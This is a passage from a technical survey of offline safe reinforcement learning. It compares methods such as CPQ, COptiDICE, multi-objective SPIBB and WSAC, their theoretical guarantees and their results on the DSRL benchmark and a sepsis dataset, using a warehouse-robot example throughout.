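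Each round also requires training a new policy and estimating its cost. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these repeated estimates take a lot of computation and can carry errors from round to round. Their practical version drops the separate evaluation step. It chooses among a few fixed penalties per unit of cost using a bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. In principle, two penalties would be enough for the warehouse, such as 0 and 50, with 0 used in a quarter of the rounds.

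### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

Guesses about unrecorded actions do more harm when the learner is searching for the best policy, because a search for high return and low cost favours actions whose return the learner overestimates or whose cost it underestimates.

An obvious remedy is to train one network to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost, and to keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, where both estimates are more reliable. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that staying close to the behaviour policy can conflict with staying within the cost budget. If half of the warehouse's records come from Fast, a policy close to them makes about 0.1 unsafe visits per trip, twice the budget. Discarding the Fast records resolves the conflict but loses high-reward stretches that the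 learner could have combined with safe ones.

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) doesn't require the learned policy to stay close to the recorded behavior. It first trains a network to compress and reconstruct the recorded actions in each state. It treats an action as unfamiliar if its compressed code differs too much from those of the recorded actions. While training the cost network, it then raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions above the budget, with a target of 1.5 times the budget.

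The cost estimates then act as a filter on the reward network, which learns from the target

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\}\;Q_r(s',a')\Big]$$

where Q_r and Q_c are the estimated future reward and cost. The indicator **1** equals 1 if the estimated cost is within the budget and 0 otherwise, so an action that looks too costly contributes nothing. Suppose the robot reaches a junction with three possible turns, and the budget is 0.05:

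| Turn | In the records? | Estimated return | Estimated cost | Cost after correction | Value that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Yes | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Straight | Yes | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Right | No | 30 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 0 |

The correction makes the robot turn left instead of turning right based on two guesses, and it keeps the value of 30 from spreading to the states that lead to the junction. Xu and colleagues also tried using the corrected costs with an adjustable penalty, but this worked badly because the inflated estimates spread to nearby familiar actions.

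The filter is stricter than a budget on average cost. It compares the cost still to come with the whole budget in every state, so the warehouse robot could not take Fast one time in four. It would always take Slow and earn 5 instead of 6.25. The filter also relies on the paper's assumption that rewards are never negative. If every safe action had a negative value, an excluded action with a value of zero would look like the best choice.

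Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated walking and running robots. The cost was the torque applied to the joints, a stand-in for motor wear, with a limit of 30. Each dataset had 2 million transitions, half from a policy that kept to the limit and half from a higher-reward policy that exceeded it. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than two baselines that combined existing offline methods with adjustable penalty weights. In one of these baselines, the penalty weights on cost and on straying from the data kept rising in turn. Le and colleagues' method, adapted to continuous actions, diverged on all three robots. CPQ sometimes stayed well below the limit because it misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

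Torque is an easy cost to estimate, though, because it depends directly on the action and appears in every record, whereas a collision may appear in one record out of thousands. The accompanying theorems don't make up for this limitation. One shows that the *estimated* cost ends up within the limit, but it doesn't bound the true cost. Another shows that the correction raises the cost of unfamiliar actions as intended, but it assumes that each of these actions has some probability in the data, so it covers rare actions but not ones that never occur.

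### Choosing how often to visit each state

CPQ cannot represent the best warehouse policy, because it accepts or rejects each action. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, went back to the classical linear program for constrained problems, which works with the visit frequencies d(s, a) of states and actions. Their method solves

$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}_{d}[r] - \alpha\, D(d\,\|\,d_{\text{data}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{d}[c]\le\kappa$$

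where D measures how far the frequencies depart from those in the records and α sets the penalty for departing. A further condition ensures that the policy is in a state only as often as its earlier moves bring it there.

The learner can't evaluate d directly without knowing the transition probabilities, so it looks for a correction w(s, a), the ratio of the new frequency to the recorded one. If half of the recorded trips were Fast and the new policy should take Fast a quarter of the time, Fast gets a weight of 0.5 and Slow a weight of 1.5. The weighted average cost is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which equals the budget. Each state–action pair has a single weight, so the weights don't multiply over a long episode. The best w has a closed-form formula given the Lagrange multiplier on cost and a value for each state. The learner therefore solves one minimisation problem, whereas earlier methods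 trained a policy, value estimates and a multiplier against each other.

Lee and colleagues found that limiting the estimated cost in this way still led to frequent violations. They explain that errors in the estimated rewards may do no harm if the actions are still ranked correctly, but the exact value of the cost estimate matters because the learner compares it with the budget. They therefore limit an upper estimate of the cost, which they compute by reweighting the records to maximize the estimated cost while keeping the reweighted data within a distance ε of the original.

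In the simplest case, the data are 100 recorded trips by Detour, two of which had an unsafe visit, so the plain estimate is 0.02. The upper estimate depends on ε, which the user chooses by hand. With ε = 0.01 the upper estimate is about 0.043, within the budget of 0.05, but with ε = 0.02 it rises to about 0.054 and Detour fails.

If no record contains an unsafe visit, reweighting the records cannot produce one, so the upper estimate is zero for every ε. In the hospital example, ten patients without any bleeding would give an upper estimate of zero, although ten patients are too few to rule out a 5% risk.

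#### Results on safe and unsafe data

The main test used 10,000 randomly generated problems with a budget of 0.1 and between 10 and 2,000 recorded trajectories. The behaviour policy's cost was 0.09 in one version, just within the budget, and 0.11 in the other.

With the safer data, the policy computed from simple counts severely exceeded the cost budget on small datasets and did not improve the reward. SPIBB with a cost penalty did better on both measures, as did COptiDICE without its upper estimate of cost. Full COptiDICE kept to the budget much more strictly, and also achieved higher reward than the count-based policy and the SPIBB version. With data from a behaviour policy that exceeded the budget, all the competitors severely exceeded it too, because they stayed close to that policy. Only full COptiDICE generally met the budget, though it lost some reward on very small datasets.

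These costs are averages over the 10,000 runs, so they can be within the budget even when many individual datasets lead to unsafe policies. Figures for the worst 1% of runs, like those Laroche and colleagues reported, would have been more informative.

Lee and colleagues also tested simulated robots, including a walker and a humanoid, with a cost of 1 for every step that broke a safety rule. When 80% of the recorded trajectories were within the cost limit, plain imitation was generally safe but got little reward. COptiDICE got significantly more reward and was more robust against violations than the other methods, though each result averages only five runs.

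Turning the weights back into a policy can introduce errors. With continuous states, COptiDICE trains a network to imitate the recorded actions, counting each one in proportion to its weight. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) gives a counterexample to this approach with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The weights recover the optimal policy if the data distribution is known exactly, but imitating a finite sample yields the worse policy with a fixed probability.

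### Coverage of dangerous states

Whether any of these estimates can be trusted depends on coverage. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy uses a state–action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

If a policy spends 5% of its steps in a passage that accounts for 0.1% of the records, the coefficient is at least 50. If the passage never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite.

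Theorems differ in which policies must have a finite coefficient. Le and colleagues' guarantee requires coverage for every possible sequence of policies, including one that drives a robot towards the nearest person at full speed. If such a robot could spend a fifth of its steps driving fast within half a metre of someone, at least 0.2% of the records would have to come from that situation to keep the coefficient at 100 or below. The same applies to every other dangerous state and every action in it. For that reason, Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider this condition impossible to meet in safety problems. Data from random actions can meet it in a simulated grid, where nobody gets hurt when the agent falls into a hole.

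The multiplier method has to estimate the cost of every policy it tries, not only the one it returns, as Ko and colleagues explain. While the multiplier is low, the preferred policy is always-Fast, and the multiplier rises only if the estimated cost shows that Fast is dangerous. If the records contain only ten Fast trips, there is an 11% chance that none of them had an unsafe visit. In that case the estimated cost is zero, so the multiplier never rises and the method returns always-Fast.

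A weaker condition requires the data to cover only one optimal policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that the coefficient measuring this coverage is often much smaller than the one for all policies. The weaker condition is enough when there is no cost budget. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the sufficient sample size grows in proportion to the coefficient, and if the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement over the behaviour policy.

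Ko and colleagues extend this kind of result to cost budgets. Their algorithm also works with frequencies instead of evaluating each policy, and it learns the policy directly, without the imitation step. The data then have to cover the best policy within the budget, which may still take Fast occasionally, but they don't have to cover every riskier policy.

### A theorem in advance or a bound from the data

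Le and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is close to optimal and its true cost exceeds the budget by at most an error term. Apart from the part due to the cap on the Lagrange multiplier, this error depends mainly on coverage and on the accuracy ε of the regressions. With γ = 0.95 and their coverage coefficient at 100, the theorem multiplies ε by about 870. Keeping this part of the excess below 0.01 therefore requires more than 7 billion records, and other factors raise the number further.

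Even with that much data, an operator couldn't confirm that the theorem applies. It assumes a certain level of coverage, which depends on where policies would go in an environment that nobody knows exactly. The weaker condition has the same problem because, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, its coefficient involves the unknown optimal policy, so nobody can compute it exactly from data. Ko and colleagues assume that the user knows an upper limit for that coefficient.

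An operator can compute a confidence bound on cost from the available records, as in the earlier test on 181 Detour trips. The bound still relies on assumptions, such as that the trips are independent, but it doesn't require a coverage coefficient. If the data are scarce, the bound is too high and the operator doesn't deploy the policy.

Lee and colleagues adapted COptiDICE's upper estimate from such a bound in CoinDICE, a 2020 method by Dai and colleagues that sets ε according to the number of records and the desired confidence. For the 100 Detour trips and 95% confidence, CoinDICE's formula gives ε = 0.038 and an upper limit of about 0.07, so Detour would fail. CoinDICE's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the stated confidence is exact only as the amount of data approaches infinity. COptiDICE lacks even this guarantee because it treats the weights as known and leaves ε to the user.

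Lee and colleagues considered using the bootstrap to compute proper confidence intervals but decided it required too much computation, because they would have to solve many evaluation problems instead of one. This objection is weaker for a single check of the finished policy on held-back records, like the one Thomas and colleagues used for return. In their experiments, Le, Xu, Lee and their colleagues all judged safety by running the finished policies in a simulator, although an offline learner is supposed to do without such trial runs.

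## 2021–2024: no worse than the baseline in return and in cost

One way to protect both return and safety is Satija and colleagues' requirement that the new policy match the baseline on every objective. They built it into SPIBB in 2021, with cost as a negative reward. If ρ_k(π) is the expected total of signal k under policy π, the new policy must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\rho_k(\pi) - \rho_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \;\text{ for every } k\big) > 1-\delta$$

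Among the policies that meet this requirement, the learner looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of the signals, using weights the user chooses. Badly chosen weights can make the learner miss an opportunity to improve, but the requirement still applies to each signal.

### One small problem per state

In every state, the algorithm solves

$$\max_\pi \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q_\lambda(s,a)$$

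subject to

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A_k(s,a)\ge 0 \;\text{ for every } k$$

Here Q̂_λ is the estimated value of an action after weighting the signals. The first constraint is Soft-SPIBB's error budget, which allows only small changes to poorly recorded actions. The second constraint, which is new, requires the new policy's actions to have an average *advantage* of at least zero for every signal. The advantage Â_k(s, a) is the estimated gain in signal k from taking action a once and then following the baseline, rather than following it throughout. The problem is a linear program.

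Suppose the warehouse robot's baseline takes Slow on 45% of trips, Fast on 45% and Detour on 10%. On average, it earns 7.55 and makes 0.092 unsafe visits per trip.

| Route | Return relative to the baseline | Unsafe visits relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | −2.55 | −0.092 |
| Fast | +2.45 | +0.108 |
| Detour | +0.45 | −0.072 |

If data are plentiful and the operator cares only about return, the best policy takes Fast on 40% of trips and Detour on 60%. It earns 8.8 and makes 0.092 unsafe visits, the same number as before. If the operator cares only about unsafe visits, the best policy takes Slow on 15% of trips and Detour on 85%, which earns 7.55 and makes 0.017 unsafe visits. The method accepts both policies, although only the second meets the warehouse's limit of 0.05.

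With less data, the error budget also limits the learner. If the errors are 0.1 for Slow and Fast and 0.2 for Detour, and ε is 0.06, the learner can move at most 0.2 of the probability to Detour. The best return is then 8.05. Without Detour, only the baseline would qualify, because taking Fast more often adds unsafe visits and taking it less often lowers the return.

The advantage constraint has to hold in each state separately, which is stricter than the original requirement. The robot can't accept slightly more danger at one junction in exchange for much less at another. It also can't choose an action that would be safe only if it behaved better than the baseline afterwards.

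### How much loss the bound allows

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value for each signal is below the baseline's by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Extra signals barely affect the statistical error. The proof uses the Soft-SPIBB theorem that includes the advantage condition, so it avoids the assumption that Scholl and colleagues showed does not hold. But it computes advantages in an estimated model, and Scholl and colleagues could not justify the original error bound for values computed that way.

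Even if the proof is sound, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows a loss of ten times V_max, but values lie between −V_max and V_max, so no policy could be worse than another by more than twice V_max. Limiting the loss to 5% of V_max would require ε = 0.0005. In a problem with 100 states and four actions, and with δ = 0.1, the paper's error formula gives an error of 0.125 for an action with 10,000 records. With ε = 0.0005, the learner could move only 0.002 of the probability from one such action to another.

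### From a relative guarantee to an absolute limit

Satija and colleagues' way of deriving an absolute limit follows from SPIBB's guarantees. Write C for true expected cost, Ĉ for cost in the estimated model and ξ for the error in the estimated change. The guarantees then have the form

$$C(\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi_b) + \big(\hat C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi_b)\big) + \xi$$

The algorithm returns a policy only if the right-hand side is at most κ.

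The mix of Slow and Detour reduces the estimated number of visits from 0.092 to 0.017, so it qualifies under the budget of 0.05 if the total error is at most 0.033. Part of this margin has to cover uncertainty about the baseline's cost. Satija and colleagues suggest bounding that uncertainty with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. If a trip has at most one unsafe visit, about 15,000 recorded trips are enough to bound the baseline's cost to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, which leaves 0.023 of the margin for ξ.

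But if ξ comes from the bound above, with γ = 0.99 and V_max = 1, ε has to be about 0.00023. A policy that close to the baseline will usually have almost the same cost, so it can't bring the cost down from 0.092 to 0.05. With the proven error term, the conversion is useful mainly when the baseline already meets or nearly meets the budget.

### Testing each signal on held-back data

Satija and colleagues also extended the held-back test of Thomas and colleagues. The algorithm estimates a candidate's return and cost by importance sampling and requires each to pass a test at confidence 1 − δ/d, where d is the number of signals. With two signals and δ = 0.1, each test may wrongly pass a candidate up to 5% of the time, so the chance that either does is at most 10%.

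The practical version mixes a new policy with the baseline in ten proportions and returns the best mixture that passes the test. The proof covers only one candidate, and testing ten on the same episodes gives a bad policy more chances to pass. The ten are similar, though, so the extra risk may be small.

In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) test only the costs. They call an update routine correct if, with probability at least 1 − δ, no cost is higher under the new policy than under the current one. The routine tests candidate policies on every cost using held-back data and keeps the current policy if none passes. The system then collects new episodes with the resulting policy and repeats the process, so only the individual updates are offline.

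The threshold for each cost can be either an acceptable limit or an estimate of the current policy's cost. The proof assumes the threshold is the current policy's true cost, so it does not account for estimation error. The same kind of error affected the thresholds in Thomas and colleagues' experiments. The routine also tests successive candidates on the same held-out data until one passes.

More seriously, importance sampling can wrongly estimate the cost as zero when the recorded actions never match the candidate's, as in Le and colleagues' racing game. The t-test's upper bound is then also zero, so even a dangerous candidate passes. When returns are positive, a test on return would usually catch this because the estimated return would also be zero, but Berducci and Grosu don't include one. Such a complete mismatch is less likely when the candidate is a small update to a policy that chooses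 its actions at random.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for 200 steps. Ordinary policy-gradient training learned faster than the method when its learning rate was well chosen. At ten times that rate, its cost fluctuated widely, while the method kept reducing cost with only small fluctuations. Each result covers five runs.

### Random grids

Satija and colleagues compared their two methods on 100 random 10 × 10 grids in which about 30% of the cells were pits. The agent had to reach the opposite corner quickly and received a penalty for every step in a pit. The baseline mixed random moves with the best policy that spends no more than two steps in pits on average. That policy's share ranged from 10% to 90%, and the datasets contained 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories. With δ = 0.1, at most 10% of the learned policies should be worse than the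 baseline in either return or cost.

A policy trained on the weighted sum alone had a high failure rate at every dataset size. Adding the advantage constraint without the error budget lowered the failure rate on large datasets, but it remained high on small ones because the estimated advantages were unreliable. Multi-objective SPIBB and the held-back test both kept the failure rate below 10% at every dataset size. Raising ε from 0.1 to 1.0 increased SPIBB's failure rate. When the researchers tuned the settings on one grid and applied them to all 100, SPIBB improved more on the baseline than the held-back test did with the same data.

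Le and colleagues' method, which adjusts a penalty on cost, often failed on the smaller datasets. No combination of settings the researchers tried prevented these failures, even though the algorithm had met its own convergence criterion.

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound rules out nothing, yet fewer than one policy in ten was worse than its baseline, so the constraints work much better than the bound suggests. But a policy fails here only if it does worse than its baseline. A baseline that is 90% random probably spends far more than two steps in pits, and a new policy that does the same counts as a success.

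The researchers also added more kinds of pits, each with its own penalty. The pattern held for up to 17 signals. With more signals, both methods became so cautious that they mostly kept the baseline.

### Treating sepsis

The same paper applies the method to hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are uncertain. The researchers grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. A second signal gave a penalty of 10 whenever a policy chose a treatment that occurred fewer than ten times for that state in the training data.

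| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Trained for survival alone | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Trained for survival, with the constraints | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Trained for both signals equally | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Trained for both equally, with the constraints | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The policy trained for survival alone chose rare treatments about twice as often as the clinicians. The policy trained with the constraints scored slightly better than the clinicians on both signals. When the two signals had equal weight, a policy trained on their weighted sum did as well as the constrained one. Satija and colleagues describe this as a rare case in which the weights happened to be suitable.

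The treatments also differed. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The policy trained for survival alone recommended vasopressors in 562 of those states, including large doses in 295. The constrained policy with equal weights recommended them in 93, including large doses in 47.

However, these scores are off-policy estimates, since nobody treated patients with the new policies, and some are implausibly high. The average stay in intensive care was about 57 hours, or 14 decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 100 is worth about 87 after 14 steps, so a policy that saved everyone would score around 87 if the recorded episodes last about that long. A score of 97.7 would require nearly every patient to survive and finish treatment within about two decisions. Even 86.8 would mean that almost nobody died, whereas about 14% of the actual patients did.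 Satija and colleagues warn that the estimates are only a proxy and that the policies aren't ready for clinical use.

Rarity is also a poor measure of danger. A treatment may be rare because few patients need it, and a common treatment may be harmful. The researchers note that some rare treatments may be essential to a better policy. When they removed every state–treatment pair with fewer than 100 records from the training data, the estimated survival score of a policy trained only for survival fell to 11.3. They also set δ to 1 for the SPIBB policies and tuned only ε. With δ at 1, the theorem allows the guarantee to fail every time, so the study gives no statistical assurance.

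### Relative pessimism

Multi-objective SPIBB needs a finite list of states. A robot's position and speed are continuous, so it requires neural networks, whose estimates for unfamiliar actions can be badly wrong. Pessimistic methods address this by judging a policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) instead judge a policy by its worst-case *advantage* over the policy that produced the data.

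Let f(s, a) be a network's estimate of future return, and f(s, π) its average over the actions that π would take in s. The method scores a policy by

$$L(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big]$$

The learner scores each candidate policy π by the average difference between the values that a function f estimates for π's actions and for the recorded ones. For each π, a second optimiser picks the f that minimises this difference while still fitting the recorded rewards and transitions. A setting β controls how closely f has to fit. The learner then looks for the policy with the best score under these unfavourable estimates.

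Three facts explain why the result should be at least as good as the behaviour policy:

- The behaviour policy scores zero for every f, because its actions and the recorded actions have the same distribution.
- If f is the true value function of π, it fits perfectly, and L is the true difference in performance multiplied by 1 − γ. The worst-case score can only be equal to this or lower.
- The winning policy scores at least as well as the behaviour policy, so its worst-case score is zero or more, and its true advantage is too.

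Suppose the data are consistent with two sets of values. Slow is worth 5 in both, but Fast is worth 10 in the first and 4 in the second. If the baseline takes each action half the time, always-Fast has an advantage of +2.5 under the first set and −0.5 under the second, so its worst case is −0.5. Always-Slow has a worst case of −2.5. The learner keeps the baseline until more data rule out the second set. Petrik and colleagues' robust baseline regret uses the same principle, but it compares a policy with the baseline across models of the environment and needs a separate error for each state–action pair.

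With unlimited data, the argument holds for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0, the method ignores rewards and imitates the behaviour policy. With N records, the argument allows a shortfall that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, if β is not too large. On one simulated hopping robot, the method beat the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while a version that used ordinary pessimism did so only in a narrow range. A wide range is useful because an offline learner has no reliable way to choose settings. Cheng and colleagues themselves chose β for their main results by running policies in the simulator.

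The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true values and that the learner's set of policies includes the behaviour policy. The second assumption can fail when people produced the data. On eight datasets based on human demonstrations, the method did worse than the behaviour policy even with a well-tuned β, as did every other offline method tested. In one task it scored 53, while the behaviour policy scored 208. Cheng and colleagues suspect that no policy in their set could reproduce the behaviour. A hospital has the same problem if doctors base doses on a patient's frailty but the records don't mention frailty.

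### Comparing return and cost

*Weighted Safe Actor-Critic* (WSAC), the method of Wei and colleagues, applies relative pessimism to both signals. One network looks for return estimates that make the new policy look worse than the reference. A second looks for cost estimates that make it look more dangerous. The policy maximises

$$L(\pi,f_r) - \lambda\,\max\{L(\pi,f_c),\,0\}$$

where f_r and f_c are the two estimates. There is a penalty only if the new policy looks more costly than the reference. In theory, λ is a large fixed number, so the learner doesn't need to adjust a price after every round as in Le and colleagues' method.

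The reference again scores zero, so the winning policy's gain in return must be at least λ times its excess cost. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1, so the excess cost is at most 1/λ. This gives Wei and colleagues' first theorem, that with unlimited data the learned policy has at least the behaviour policy's return and a cost at most 1/λ higher. At λ = 20, cost can rise by at most 0.05 per step on average, where the largest possible cost per step is 1.

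With N records, the theorem adds statistical and optimisation error terms to both comparisons, and the allowed increase in cost becomes V_max/λ, where V_max = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and λ = 20, the allowed increase is 5, which makes the bound useless because average costs lie between −1 and 1. Limiting the increase to 0.01 at the same γ requires λ = 10,000. A larger λ also widens the range of values the optimiser must handle, so the optimiser generally needs more rounds.

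Reducing the statistical error also takes a lot of data. At γ = 0.99, bringing its main term down to 0.01 takes about a billion records, even for tiny sets of candidate networks and policies. This estimate ignores an unspecified constant.

#### Coverage of one policy

The main advance is that Wei and colleagues' theorem requires the data to cover only the reference policy, not every policy the learner might try. It also measures coverage by an average, instead of by the worst ratio between how often the reference visits a state and how often the data contain it. If the reference spends 5% of its steps in states that make up 0.1% of the data, the worst ratio is 50, but the theorem's coefficient is about 1.8. When the reference is the behaviour policy, the coefficient is exactly 1.

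Wei and colleagues conjecture that methods which adjust a weight on cost need the data to cover every policy they try. The later method of Ko and colleagues adjusts such a weight, but it needs the data to cover only one policy and doesn't need a reference policy. The conjecture therefore seems to be wrong, at least under Ko and colleagues' assumptions about what the networks can represent.

#### Small-scale tests

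In a small problem with a finite number of states and a cost limit of 0.1, WSAC produced a safe policy with a better return even when the behaviour policy was unsafe. Its average cost over ten runs was 0.014. Without the term that makes the estimates fit the data, the cost rose to 0.323 and the reward fell. Removing the one-sided penalty barely changed either figure, so this test gives no evidence that the penalty helps.

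Wei and colleagues also tested a neural version on four simulated control tasks, with three training runs for each. They scaled costs so that 1 was the limit.

| Task | Imitation: reward | Imitation: cost | WSAC: reward | WSAC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| CarCircle | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| PointButton | 0.26 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| PointPush | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

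WSAC was the only method in the comparison that met the limit on all four tasks, but on two of them its reward was about half that of plain imitation. If imitation approximates the behaviour policy well, WSAC lowered costs but didn't consistently match the baseline's return.

The neural version also differs from the one in the theorem. It replaces the weighted measure of fit with an ordinary squared error, uses separate settings for return and cost, adds a margin to the cost estimates, and lets λ vary between 1 and 20 during training. These changes may contribute as much to the low costs as the comparison with a reference does.

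### When the reference is unsafe

Like multi-objective SPIBB, WSAC can return a policy that exceeds the budget if its reference policy does. Its objective doesn't include the budget. Subtracting the budget from every recorded cost wouldn't help, because this changes both policies' estimated costs by the same amount, leaving the difference unchanged. The objective also doesn't reward reducing cost below the reference's level, because the penalty is one-sided. WSAC may still find a safer policy, as it did in the small test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

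Wei and colleagues' theorem allows the reference to differ from the behaviour policy, as long as the data cover it. If half the recorded trips are Slow and half are Fast, always-Slow can be the reference. The theorem then limits unsafe visits to the error terms, but the reference return is only 5, compared with 7.5 for the old policy. A better reference is Fast on one trip in four, which earns 6.25 and exactly meets the limit of 0.05.

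Wei and colleagues note that if the reference is the best policy within the budget, the learned policy will also be close to the best. But their algorithm compares each candidate with the reference during training, so the user must already have that policy. A user who has only a reference that seems safe must first establish its cost. If the reference has never run on its own, the user must estimate its cost through off-policy evaluation with the same records.

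## 2023–2026: shared benchmarks and the move to zero violations

Before 2023, researchers working on cost budgets mostly tested their methods on tasks they chose themselves, so it was hard to tell which method kept to a budget most reliably. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as a preprint in 2023, supplied a common test, usually called DSRL after its software package. Researchers have tested all the later methods described below on DSRL.

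### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL has 38 simulated tasks. In 16, a small robot or car navigates among hazards, and in five, a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. In another eight, a ball, car, drone or "ant" runs or circles within a marked area. The last nine are driving tasks, with costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

Liu and colleagues collected the data by training online algorithms that enforce a cost budget, which they gradually tightened or loosened. They merged the resulting trajectories and thinned out those with nearly the same total reward and total cost, leaving more than 75,000. These range from harmless trajectories to some with a total cost in the hundreds.

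Records from a hospital or warehouse would look different, since they mostly show one way of working. The thinning also changed how often each kind of behaviour occurs, so the average return in a dataset isn't the return of any policy that someone used. Researchers can use DSRL to test whether a policy keeps to a budget, but it has no natural baseline for the policy to match.

The benchmark reports two scores:

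$$\text{reward} = \frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}, \qquad \text{cost} = \frac{C}{\kappa}$$

R and C are the policy's average return and average total cost in test episodes, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task. The budget κ is 20, 40 or 80 for the navigation and speed-limit tasks, and 10, 20 or 40 for the others. Liu and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds at each budget and 20 test episodes per run. A method counts as safe on a task if its cost score, averaged over all 180 episodes, is below 1.

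This standard is lenient. Suppose a method's policies have an average cost of 15 under each of three budgets, 10, 20 and 40. Their scores are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so the method counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest budget by 50%.

The standard also doesn't account for chance variation in the test episodes. On the AntCircle task, one method counts as safe with an average score of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 2.67. Even if the 180 episodes were independent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit would be about 1.29, so the true average could easily be above 1.

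Like Cheng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues chose the methods' settings by running policies in the simulator, so someone with only recorded data should expect worse results.

### How the earlier methods fared

The table covers six of the seven methods compared, with totals calculated from the published results for each task. BCQ-Lag adds an adjustable cost penalty to an offline method that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones.

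| Method | Tasks with a cost score below 1 (of 38) | Average reward | Average cost score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all the data | 7 | 0.49 | 2.87 |
| Imitate only trajectories within the budget | 31 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 21 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 0.56 | 2.96 |
| Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) | 20 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 0.46 | 2.66 |

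Imitating only the trajectories within the budget met the budget on more tasks than any method designed for safe offline learning, but earned less reward than most of them. CPQ was erratic. Its average cost was 10 and 13 times the budget on two button-pressing tasks and almost zero on the nine driving tasks, where its returns were below the lowest recorded return.

Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to errors in estimated cost. Underestimating cost removes the penalty for dangerous behaviour, and overestimating it makes the policy overcautious. COptiDICE uses an upper estimate of cost to guard against these errors, but it still exceeded the budget on 30 tasks.

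They also altered the data. With fewer trajectories, most algorithms produced more dangerous policies, although the Constrained Decision Transformer was little affected. Another test removed the higher-return trajectories from the low-cost half of the data, so that high returns seemed to require high cost. This usually raised both reward and cost on the running and circling tasks. When up to 10% of the data consisted of dangerous trajectories relabelled as safe and rewarding, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, which cover navigation and speed limits.

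#### Lucky trajectories

The Constrained Decision Transformer is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that learns to predict the next recorded action from what came before it and from the return and cost of the rest of the trajectory. It doesn't estimate the cost of a policy. At deployment, the user enters a high return and a low cost, and the network outputs the actions it associates with them. One trained network can therefore serve several cost budgets, whereas the other methods in the comparison need retraining for each.

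The weakness of this approach is that a good outcome may be due to luck. Suppose half of the warehouse's recorded trips are Slow and half are Fast, and an operator asks for a return of 10 with no unsafe visits. Many recorded trips match this request, because 80% of Fast trips have no unsafe visit, and all the matching trips are Fast. The network therefore takes Fast and averages 0.2 unsafe visits per trip.

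Imitating only safe trajectories reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the operator discards every trip with an unsafe visit, Fast still makes up 44% of the remaining trips. A policy that imitates these trips averages 0.089 unsafe visits per trip, only slightly below the original 0.1 and still well above the budget of 0.05.

Liu and colleagues report that the Constrained Decision Transformer struggled on highly random tasks, whose data contain trajectories with high reward and low cost because of lucky starting positions. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) provides further evidence from eight tasks where a robot reaches goals or presses buttons. The method exceeded the budget at every cost target tried, down to a fifth of the budget, and its actual cost barely changed with the target. This would be expected if luck largely determined the recorded costs.

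#### Imitating everything

Haroon and Fleming also measured what happens when a policy imitates all the data, on five speed-limit tasks with a budget of 20 and ten navigation tasks with a budget of 25. Some of the costs were:

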